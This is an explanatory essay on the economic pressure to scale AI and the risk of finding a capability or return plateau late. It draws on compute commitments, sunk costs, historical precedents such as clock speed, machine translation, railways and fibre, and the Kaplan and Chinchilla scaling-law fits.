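# Economic pressure to scale general-purpose AI, and the risk of finding a capability plateau only after heavy investment

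## What a capability plateau is and why it could be discovered late

Developers train a general-purpose AI model once on broad data, and people then use it for many tasks, from writing software to planning a trip. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete largely by training bigger and costlier models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) attributes most of the past decade's advances to larger training runs. A capability plateau would be the point where spending more on training produced models that could do no more than the previous ones.

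Bengio and colleagues found that models were still improving, and they considered a plateau, a slowdown, steady progress and an acceleration all plausible by 2030. A plateau would be expensive mainly because developers contract for chips, buildings and electricity years before they can use them, while the best evidence on whether the purchase was wise comes from the finished model.

People concerned with catastrophic risk care about this because the pressure to scale may make developers less cautious, and because finding a plateau late may change how they behave. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has admitted that the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition should encourage firms to prevent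 many ordinary accidents, but that firms neglect catastrophic ones. As evidence of this neglect, it cites stories of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities.

### How developers make and sell a model

Work on a model starts with pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. The model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a passage of text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Researchers score the result with the pretraining loss, which is the average error of these predictions over a large body of text:

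loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of log 4, or about 1.39. If the probability were 1/2, the loss would be 0.69. Lower loss is better, and some researchers call this quantity log-perplexity. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) credits this simple procedure, applied to an equally large model and dataset, with making the current wave of AI possible.

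According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, and "scaling" usually means increasing that number.

A pretrained model can continue text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. Part of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks, such as mathematics problems with checkable answers, and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Developers typically alternate this further training with testing until the model meets their specification, then sell access to it by subscription or by usage. Running the trained model to answer a customer's request is called inference, and the computation this uses is called inference compute. Models that work through a problem in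 many written steps before answering need much more of it.

Inference costs rise and fall with use, so when customers pay, revenue comes in alongside the costs. But the developer has to pay for data, researchers' salaries, failed experiments, pretraining and reinforcement learning before the model earns any revenue. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million, and expect $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. The final run is only part of what a developer spends. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, and $2.4 billion to serve customers. (An S-1 is the prospectus that a company files before selling shares to the American public.) Revenue of $16.28 billion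 more than covered both, but it came from models Anthropic had already finished, while most of the computing spending went towards models that had not yet earned anything.

### Loss, capability and return

The claim that AI has "hit a wall" could mean several different kinds of limit. For example, a developer might have a model with a pretraining loss of 1.90 that solves 60 of 100 realistic office tasks, and spend a further $1 billion on a successor.

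Suppose the successor uses ten times the training compute and its loss comes out at 1.899. This is a loss plateau, meaning that more scale has stopped lowering the pretraining loss by a useful amount. The developer might still do well, because better reinforcement learning could lift the successor to 75 tasks out of 100, and customers might pay an extra $3 billion for it. Real models have gained abilities without further pretraining. Bengio and colleagues mention that models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

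Suppose instead that the loss falls to 1.80, as the developer predicted, and the successor still solves 60 tasks. It predicts text better on average, but the improvement is in things like phrasing and rare names, which no office task depends on. If further spending on training keeps giving this result, the developer has reached a capability plateau. If the successor is cheaper to run, however, the developer could still earn the billion back by cutting its price and winning enough new customers.

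In a return plateau, models still improve, but the added revenue no longer covers the added cost. For example, the loss falls to 1.80 and the successor solves 70 tasks, but customers pay only $400 million more for it over its lifetime.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, comes close to being an example of a return plateau, though one model is not enough to establish one. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated that OpenAI took in about $6 billion during the four months in which GPT-5 was its leading model and spent about $4 billion of that on inference. The remaining $2 billion was well short of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before the release. One reason was that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the GPT-5 base model within three months. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge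 that research costs cannot be cleanly assigned to a single product, that some of the research will carry over into later models, and that OpenAI's revenue was tripling each year. Their estimate does show that a model can be better than its predecessor and still fail to pay for itself before a rival replaces it.

Further investment can also remain worthwhile after gains on a test start to shrink, so a flattening curve is weak evidence about returns. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, projected how often AI-written computer programs would pass their tests as training budgets grew. Raising the budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the projected pass rate from about 65% to about 75%, but the rate reached only about 80% at $1 billion and 90% at $1 trillion. The dollar figures are old, and CSET noted that inventive use of existing models had already beaten these pass rates.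 Even so, a shrinking gain may still be worth the money, since a few percentage points can separate a program that someone must check from one that they can simply use. *From AGI to ASI* likewise ties the point at which further investment stops being viable to what the AI earns.

### The order of commitment and discovery

A generation of models goes through roughly the following steps. Many developers rent the building and chips from hyperscalers, the few companies that build and run the largest data centres, but the order is much the same.

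| Step | What the developer commits | What the developer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money | Promises to investors and lenders | Forecasts only |
| Sign for chips and power | Payments in future years | Results of small experiments |
| Build | Construction costs or advance payments | Results of small experiments |
| Train | Months of computing and staff time | Pretraining loss, while the run is under way |
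| Test | Little by comparison | Capability: whether the model is good enough |
| Sell | Inference costs, now with revenue | Return: whether customers pay enough |

The developer doesn't find out whether the model is good enough until the fifth step, when it tests the model after reinforcement learning. By then it has paid for, or promised to pay for, nearly everything in the rows above. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a model is in practice. A model may therefore pass the developer's tests, and the developer may learn only from sales after launch that it isn't useful enough.

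Larger projects tend to have longer lead times, meaning the delay between committing money to chips, power or buildings and being able to use them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that it takes about half a year to buy chips worth up to $1 billion, one to two years to construct a data centre of around $3 billion, and four to five years to build a new chip factory, which would become necessary at a scale of around $300 billion. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. There are exceptions, such as the cluster of more than 100,000 chips that Elon Musk's company xAI built in 122 days.

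Computing capacity takes longer to obtain than many models stay in use, so a developer testing this year's model has already contracted for the capacity that will train and serve the next one. In December 2025, Anthropic had to decide how much computing to buy for 2027. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reports that Amodei called this a "real dilemma", because data centres can take years to set up and nobody knows how fast the economic value of AI will grow. According to *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, published by Sources, he said that a company loses customers to competitors if it buys too little and risks bankruptcy if it buys too much. He wanted to buy an amount that Anthropic could afford even in its 10th-percentile scenario, one worse than nine in ten of the futures it considered likely.

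Fast growth leaves little margin for error in forecasting. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and in an interview covered by Fortune (2026), Amodei described the risk of relying on that trend. If the company bought enough computing for a forecast $1 trillion in revenue but earned $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. If its forecast were 20% below actual revenue, it would only lose some customers. By November 2026, Anthropic's actual obligations, mostly for computing, had reached $900.9 billion, spread over the years to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

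Rapid growth also makes trouble hard to see in a company's accounts. In *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, Dubach describes Amodei's suggestion to treat each model as a small company, with its training cost as the investment. In an invented example, model A costs $1 billion to train and then earns $2 billion after inference costs. While A is on sale, the developer spends $10 billion training model B. That year's accounts show a loss of $8 billion, although A earned twice its training cost. The accounts would be the same whether B went on to earn $20 billion, making it a sound investment, or turned out only slightly better than A and earned $4 billion, losing the developer $6 billion.

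Investors can partly protect themselves against a plateau by scaling up in stages. Epoch AI expects them to prefer steps of perhaps ten times the previous scale, pausing after each to deploy the product and check the returns, over a single thousandfold jump. This limits the loss from a plateau to the cost of one step. However, each step costs more than the last, and longer lead times mean investors wait longer to learn the results. A competitor that does not pause may also take their customers in the meantime.

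### Limits that show early and limits that show late

Some obstacles to scaling are visible before construction begins. A developer can ask an electricity company how much power it can deliver and by when, and chipmakers can say how many chips they expect to produce. The supply of text can also be estimated. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10¹³ tokens of high-quality text on the public internet, and leading models already train on datasets approaching that size. The analyses they review found no fundamental bottleneck in chips or energy to continued growth in training compute until around 2030. Such a shortage can delay a project or make it more expensive, but the developer has a chance to discover it while the plans can still change.

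The harder case is when a developer gets all the chips and power it wanted and the model still disappoints. Before a large training run, developers train a series of small models, fit a formula called a scaling law that relates loss to model size, data or compute, and extend the curve to the scale they are considering. According to Bengio and colleagues, the pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, and both developers and investors use it to guide major decisions. Bengio and colleagues add that the pattern is based on past observations and isn't guaranteed to continue, so it may fail at scales beyond those anyone has tried.

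A scaling law for loss also predicts the wrong thing for investors, because loss is a technical measure and not something customers pay for. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though its technical improvement was in line with scaling laws. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) had already described this mismatch, in which smooth, predictable scaling helps to justify investment inside large institutions while great uncertainty remains about the full range of what the resulting models can do. A loss plateau is thus the easiest of the three to anticipate from small experiments. A capability plateau is harder, and a return plateau is harder still because it also depends on customers and rivals.

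### Sunk cost

A sunk cost is money that a person or company cannot get back. The textbook advice is to ignore it and compare only future costs and returns. Suppose a developer has spent $8 billion on a data centre with no resale value and needs another $2 billion to finish it. If the finished building will bring in $3 billion, the developer should finish it, even though the whole project loses $7 billion. If it will bring in only $1 billion, the developer should stop. Continuing in that case to avoid "wasting" the first $8 billion is the sunk-cost fallacy.

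A contract can make a cost sunk before anyone has paid it. A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease computing capacity in future years, and the buyer often owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Kahn reports that Anthropic must pay much of what it has promised its suppliers even if it doesn't use the capacity, while many of its own customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the advance commitments behind frontier-scale investment as "costly to modify".

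Developers can recover some of this money. They can use chips bought for a training run to serve customers or run other experiments, and they may be able to sublet capacity if others still want it. Subletting would be harder if a plateau affected the whole industry, since every developer would have spare capacity to offer at the same time.

Such contracts change what a sensible developer does after a bad result. If it owes $10 billion for next year's computing regardless, using that computing for another large training run adds little cost, mainly staff time and any electricity the contract leaves out. A modest chance of a better model may justify the run. The developer could therefore rationally keep scaling for a year or two after its own tests had turned discouraging, and an outsider watching the size of its training runs would see no sign of the change.

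## Before 2020: earlier technologies that met a limit after the money was spent

Investors in several older technologies found a limit only after spending heavily. In some cases the technology stopped improving, as in a capability plateau. In others it worked as planned but customers paid too little or too late, as in a return plateau. Processor clock speed is probably the closest precedent for AI scaling, because chipmakers planned products and factories around a trend that had held for decades.

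### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it performs per second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), the performance of a single processor grew about a hundredfold per decade until 2004, mainly because clock speeds rose.

The trend had a physical explanation. In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out what happens when a chipmaker shrinks a transistor and lowers its voltage in the same proportion. The power a transistor uses in switching follows

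power ∝ C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it must move per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose every dimension and the voltage shrink to 0.7 of their old values. C falls to 0.7 and V² to 0.49, while f can rise by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Multiplied together, these give 0.49 of the old power. The transistor also takes up 0.49 of the old area, so power per unit area stays the same. The chipmaker gets twice as many transistors on the chip, each 1.4 times as fast, and the chip runs no hotter. This is Dennard scaling.

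It ended because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. If the supply voltage falls, the threshold has to fall too or the transistor becomes slow, but a transistor with a low threshold never turns fully off. The current that leaks through it follows

leakage ∝ exp(−V_th / (n × kT/q))

Here V_th is the threshold voltage, n is a constant a little above 1, and kT/q is a voltage that depends only on temperature, not on transistor size, and is about 26 millivolts at room temperature. Figures in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, imply that each 80-millivolt cut in the threshold voltage multiplies leakage by about ten. They found that from the 130-nanometre generation of chips onwards, supply voltage fell slowly if at all. With V fixed, the same shrink leaves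 each transistor using as much power as before in half the area, so heat per unit area doubles.

Chipmakers had also used up much of their room to raise clock speeds. They had been doubling clock speed with each generation, although Dennard's scaling rules accounted for only a 1.4-fold increase. Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, attributed the other factor of 1.4 to designing chips to do less work in each clock cycle, a method that was itself nearing its limit.

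All of this was public. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a comment on an online forum, points out that Dennard's own paper had said leakage would not scale. It was harder to predict whether engineers would find a way around it. In February 2001 Patrick Gelsinger, Intel's chief technology officer, told the industry's main design conference that power consumption ruled out "business as usual" and proposed putting several processors on one chip. But Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, also predicted clock speeds of 20 to 30 GHz by 2010. Intel had some reason to distrust cautious forecasts. In 1989 it had predicted a processor in 2000 would run at just over 0.25 GHz, but by 2000 it was selling chips several times faster.

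Intel's product plans followed the optimistic forecast. *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4* (Grevstad, 2001) reported that Intel expected the Pentium 4 design, then running at 2 GHz, to reach 10 GHz in its lifetime. The industry's joint roadmap forecast about 11.5 GHz for 2010 and 28.8 GHz for 2016, although Kahng's presentation of it also said that clock speed could no longer double with each generation. In February 2002, about a year before chip speeds flattened, the New York Times article *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing* (Markoff, 2002) reported that part of an experimental Intel chip had reached 10 GHz.

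Chipmakers' large commitment was to new factories, which each cost more than $1.5 billion and took about two years to build (Corcoran, 2001). Corcoran described chipmakers as betting that researchers would find solutions in time. Without a design change, the most powerful processors could have needed more than 1,000 watts by 2004.

Intel had a commercial reason to keep raising clock speeds. In The Register's *Happy 40th birthday, Intel 4004!* (2011), the Intel engineer Steve Pawlowski said of high clock speeds that "that's what people bought at the time". He recalled that Intel recognized the power problem when server buyers refused to go beyond 130 watts per processor. Meanwhile, Intel's smaller rival AMD had released a more efficient chip without pursuing higher clock speeds.

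In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the next Pentium 4, and Jayhawk, a related server chip. Tejas had been due the following year, according to *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon* (Burt, 2004). An Intel spokesman told IT World Canada that the decision had nothing to do with engineering or manufacturing difficulties, but Pawlowski's later account makes that hard to believe. Within two weeks the New York Times reported that Intel had publicly acknowledged a "thermal wall" and was disbanding one of its most advanced design groups (quoted in MacDailyNews, *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors*, 2004). An analyst quoted in *Intel’s Menu Chocked with Dual-Core, Mobile Chips* (Singer, 2004) noticed that Intel's president denied a power problem in the newest chips while also talking of "hitting a power wall".

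Intel adopted the solution Gelsinger had proposed in 2001. It brought forward its chips with two processors, or cores, by 12 to 18 months, according to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*. The power formula shows why this helped. Cutting both clock speed and voltage by 20% reduces a core's power use to 0.8 × 0.64, or about half, of its former level. Two such cores use about as much power as one did before and together do up to 1.6 times as much work.

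Multiple cores speed up a program only if its work can be split between them. If two cores that are each 20% slower replace a single core, a program that must run in sequence becomes 20% slower, while one with half its work split between the cores finishes about 6% sooner. The National Research Council found that programmers had learned to run separate tasks on two or four cores but had mostly not divided up individual tasks. Transistor counts kept rising exponentially, while single-processor performance grew only about twofold per decade after 2004. Computing still advanced, but software developers had to do much more of the work to benefit.

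### Machine translation, Lighthill and expert systems

The earliest well-known disappointment in AI research was machine translation, funded by the American government. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer translating about sixty Russian sentences, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. The organisers suggested that the problem might be solved within a few years. Government agencies then spent around $20 million on it.

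Larger dictionaries and more rules did not produce good translations. Hutchins (2014) describes growing disillusion as researchers met "semantic barriers", problems that required the computer to understand the text. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example "The box was in the pen". A reader knows that a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, so this pen must be an enclosure for a child, but no dictionary entry or grammar rule supplied that knowledge.

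In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee, ALPAC, to review machine translation. *Language and Machines* (ALPAC, 1966) found it slower and less accurate than human translation, and twice as expensive. The poor quality was a technical limit, but the higher cost was a commercial one. ALPAC also found no shortage of human translators, so even a better system would have had a small market. Nelson (1967) could name only a few American institutions still working on machine translation. ALPAC had called $2.5 to $3 million a year reasonable for the computational study of language, but according to Hutchins (1996), its report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years.

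Britain's equivalent came in 1973, when the Science Research Council published a review of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program choosing among 10 options at each step has 100,000 possible sequences to consider after five steps and 10²⁰ after twenty. On a computer a thousand times faster, it could look only three steps further ahead. Programs that did well on toy problems therefore failed on realistic ones. The government then withdrew support from AI research at most British universities. This limit was technical, but it applied to programs that search through possibilities one by one. Whether a program could learn which possibilities to ignore remained an open question.

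In the 1980s private companies supplied more of the money. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system, a program that applied rules collected from human specialists, to choose the parts for each customer's computer. The company credited the system, called XCON, with saving tens of millions of dollars a year. Results like this persuaded other companies to buy expert systems and Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI.

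The Lisp-machine market, worth roughly half a billion dollars, collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun had become fast enough to run the same programs for much less money. This limit was commercial, since the Lisp machines still worked. Expert systems also had a technical problem. They failed on cases their rules did not cover, and each new rule could interfere with old ones, so a large system became expensive to maintain. Many companies found that the savings didn't justify the upkeep.

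### Railways and optical fibre

Railway investors in the 1840s had no reason to doubt the technology. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, opened in 1830, had paid dividends of nearly 10% a year, and promoters offered similar returns on new lines. In 1846 Parliament authorised about 9,500 miles of railway. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at around 7% of Britain's national income, and commentators now compare spending on AI with that share.

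The first railway lines had connected the busiest places. Many later ones served smaller towns or competed for the same passengers, so they earned less per mile. Investors could buy a share by paying perhaps a tenth of its price, but the company could then demand the rest as construction went on. They therefore owed money for new lines even after they had begun to doubt the lines' value, like an AI developer with a compute commitment. The Times was warning of excess by 1845, and by 1850 railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their peak value. Around a third of the authorised mileage was never built. The rest stayed in use, much of it for more than a century, but this did not help shareholders who had sold in 1850.

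The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s followed a similar course. American companies invested roughly $500 billion in the five years after Congress opened up the market in 1996, much of it borrowed. Many relied on the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, but in 1998 Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated that it was doubling only once a year. At that rate traffic grows eightfold in three years, compared with nearly 2,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days.

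Better equipment made the surplus worse. Engineers learned to send many colours of light down a single fibre, so each strand could carry far more data than it could when companies planned their networks. Prices fell, and most of the new fibre lay unused. Global Crossing, which had built an undersea network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. A Singaporean company later bought just over 60% of the business for $250 million. Online video and other services eventually needed the capacity, but much of the profit went to people who had bought it cheaply.

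### How far the comparisons carry over to AI

These cases all ended in disappointment, so they cannot show how often a trusted trend fails. Chipmakers had overcome earlier obstacles many times. Their roadmap used "red brick" to mark a requirement that nobody yet knew how to meet, and the industry expected to find solutions as it went along. In 2001 a reader of the roadmap could not easily have distinguished leakage from the problems that engineers would solve on schedule.

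Like AI's scaling laws, the clock-speed trend was smooth, long-lived and central to investment. But Dennard derived his rules from physics, and the same physics showed which assumption would fail. Scaling laws are formulas fitted to past results, so AI developers may get less warning of where these formulas will stop holding. Machine translation in the 1950s had a successful demonstration behind it but no such trend. Railway and fibre investors trusted trends in demand, so their losses are better evidence about a return plateau than about a capability plateau.

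The people who first saw a limit were often close to the technology or the data. Dennard and later Gelsinger, Intel's technology chief, recognised the limit from leakage, and two AT&T researchers recognised the one in internet traffic. Their knowledge did not stop the spending. Intel changed course three years after Gelsinger's speech, when customers refused hotter chips. If AI follows this pattern, some of a developer's staff will recognise a plateau well before the developer cancels anything, and its public statements in the meantime will be poor evidence of whether a plateau exists. ALPAC is a partial exception, since the funders appointed a committee to look for the problem.

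ALPAC also shows the harm in treating one method's limit as permanent. Computers now translate well using models that learn from large amounts of text, which researchers in the 1960s lacked the data and computing power to build. The American government could stop funding research quickly because it was paying year by year. An AI developer that owes money for computing until the 2030s has less freedom to stop, and more reason to look for another method.

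How much investors could recover depended on how long the assets lasted and whether they had another use. If demand arrives seven years late, fibre with a 25-year working life still has 18 years left, and its second owner can profit from it. Companies commonly write off AI chips over five or six years, so the chips would have little value by then, although the buildings and power connections would still be useful. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do the same work for less money and electricity, so a slump in AI investment that also slowed chip development would keep old chips competitive for longer.

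AI chips are more flexible than fibre or track. An AI developer can put training chips to other work, much as Intel could use its 90-nanometre manufacturing process for dual-core processors after it gave up on Tejas. Most AI chips are also in use, unlike the unused fibre of 2002. However, this is weaker evidence of demand than it seems, since most of Anthropic's computing, by Kahn's figures, goes to research and future models. If larger models stopped paying off, the company would need to find another use for most of that capacity.

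## 2020 to 2022: scaling laws make returns on computing power look predictable

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published formulas that predict a language model's pretraining loss from its size, training data and training compute. With these scaling laws, a developer could estimate how well a larger model would predict text before paying to train it. The first version contained a mistake, and several companies trained very large models inefficiently before DeepMind corrected it.

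### How researchers fit a scaling law

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Researchers make a scaling law by fitting a formula to the losses of many small models and extending it to larger ones.

The formula is usually a power law, in which multiplying the size by a fixed amount always multiplies the loss by another fixed amount. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted this one to models trained on ample text:

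loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters. The formula gives a loss of 3.37 for 10 million parameters, 2.83 for 100 million and 2.38 for 1 billion. Each tenfold increase in size reduces the loss to 84% of its previous value, so the points form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Extending the line to 10 billion parameters gives 1.99, which was a forecast because the largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters.

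Kaplan and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trained models on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They found similar power laws for the amount of data and for training compute. A tenfold increase in compute reduced the loss by about 11%, and this relation held over eight orders of magnitude with no sign of deviation. The network's design mattered much less. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. A developer could therefore expect more compute to improve its model even without a better design.

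The power law had to fail somewhere, because it predicts that the loss will approach zero and no model can predict every word of a text it hasn't seen. Kaplan and colleagues estimated where this might happen. They recommended increasing the amount of text only slowly as compute grew, but their law for data limited how low the loss could go with a given amount of text. With enough compute, the compute law would therefore predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. The two curves crossed at roughly 9 × 10²³ operations, one trillion parameters and one trillion tokens, though each number could be wrong by a factor of ten. They conjectured that language models of this kind might reach their best possible performance around that point.

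They also warned that they had no solid theory for any of these laws, which made it hard to know when to trust them.

### The 2022 formula

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data:

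L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| L | Pretraining loss | Calculated |
| N | Number of parameters | Chosen by the developer |
| D | Number of training tokens | Chosen by the developer |
| E | Irreducible loss, which no amount of scale removes | 1.69 |
| A | Size of the penalty for having too few parameters | 406.4 |
| α | How quickly more parameters shrink that penalty | 0.34 |
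| B | Size of the penalty for having too little text | 410.7 |
| β | How quickly more text shrinks that penalty | 0.28 |

The irreducible loss exists because text is partly unpredictable. After "She ordered a cup of", even a perfect model could not predict with certainty whether "tea" or "coffee" comes next.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations. To multiply compute by ten and split the increase evenly, a developer multiplies both N and D by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The table shows two such increases, starting from a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Figures are rounded.

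| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 | |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.865 | 0.072 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 | 0.051 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the loss that remains above E, so each improvement is smaller than the last. If the first run cost $10 million and cost rose in proportion to compute, the second run would cost $90 million more and reduce the loss by 0.072. The third would cost a further $900 million and reduce it by 0.051. Each unit of improvement from the third run would therefore cost about 14 times as much as one from the second.

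Each loss corresponds to a geometric average of the probabilities a model assigns to the correct tokens. This average is 14.4% for the first model and 16.3% for the third, and it would be 18.5% for a model at the irreducible loss. The hundredfold increase in compute raises the average only slightly, but small average gains can come with large changes in what a model can do.

### Models too large for their data

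Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times more compute to make the model about five times larger and use only about twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this advice to the development of very large models such as OpenAI's GPT-3. Other companies followed, and most trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of model size.

Hoffmann and colleagues instead found, using three methods, that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and found the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, tried many model sizes within each, and fitted a parabola to find the best size. Third, they derived the best balance from the formula above.

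DeepMind tested the result by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. In the table below, the compute column is 6 × N × D and the last column is the loss predicted by the 2022 formula. The companies trained on different text, so their measured losses would not be directly comparable.

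| Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Loss by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 2.002 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.993 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 1.991 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.937 |

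By this formula, Megatron-Turing NLG needed 2.7 times GPT-3's compute to lower the loss by about 0.01. In the first three rows, developers were adding parameters while holding the amount of text almost constant, so an observer who saw only those rows might have wrongly concluded that scaling had reached a loss plateau. The formula also implies that a model with 35 billion parameters trained on 700 billion tokens would have matched Gopher's loss with less than a third of Gopher's compute.

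Chinchilla's test results supported the correction. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% of questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. Forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on a few subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. It was also cheaper to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

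According to Hoffmann and colleagues, part of the 2020 error came from the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Training works best when the learning rate falls to a low value as the run ends. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, so the loss measured partway through a run was higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. This distorted their estimate of how much data each model size needed. Kaplan and colleagues also relied on smaller models, many with under 100 million parameters, and the relation between compute and the best model size bends slightly as models grow.

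The mistake was hard to notice because the new models still did better than the old ones, and nobody had trained a well-balanced model of similar cost to compare them with. GPT-3 cost an estimated several million dollars to train, so the waste was modest by later standards. The same misallocation would waste roughly $350 million in a run costing $500 million, the computing cost that Bengio and colleagues give for a leading run.

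The correction also weakened the case for the limit that Kaplan and colleagues had calculated, because that limit depended on the slow growth in data that they recommended. Chinchilla used more text than they had calculated for the crossing point, and nearly as much compute, and it outperformed its predecessors. But developers now needed far more text. The last row of the worked example uses 14 trillion tokens, more than the estimated supply of high-quality public text.

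Twenty training tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb. This ratio gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. To reduce that cost, some developers train smaller models on much more text than the rule suggests.

### The recheck of the 2022 fit

The 2022 formula had errors of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of DeepMind's results from a published graph by reading the position and colour of each point. They then fitted the same formula again and got different constants:

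L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

They traced the difference to two causes. DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. The software that searched for the best constants had also stopped too early, because DeepMind had averaged the errors across its models instead of summing them. DeepMind's researchers confirmed the second cause.

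The early stop had also made the results look far more certain than they were. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify the margins of error it reported, but it had probably done fewer than 500.

The recheck supported the rule of thumb. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted DeepMind's other two methods and its own choice of 20 for Chinchilla. The new constants gave about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the guidance held up well. However, a March 2026 paper by Czech and colleagues, cited in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), reports systematic biases in the parabola method, one of DeepMind's other two methods.

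The recheck was less encouraging for someone deciding whether to fund a much larger model. With the new constants, the losses in the worked example become 1.974, 1.921 and 1.886, so a hundredfold increase in compute reduces the loss by 0.088 instead of 0.123, or nearly 30% less. Although the original and revised curves were fitted to largely the same experiments, the gap between their predictions grows from 0.037 at Chinchilla's scale to 0.072 at a hundred times its compute. Their estimates of the irreducible loss, 1.69 and 1.82, differ by 0.13.

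The best balance of model size and training data was also less certain at larger scales. For training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit was compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues had acknowledged that they had only two comparable large runs, Gopher and Chinchilla, and no runs at intermediate scales to check the curve.

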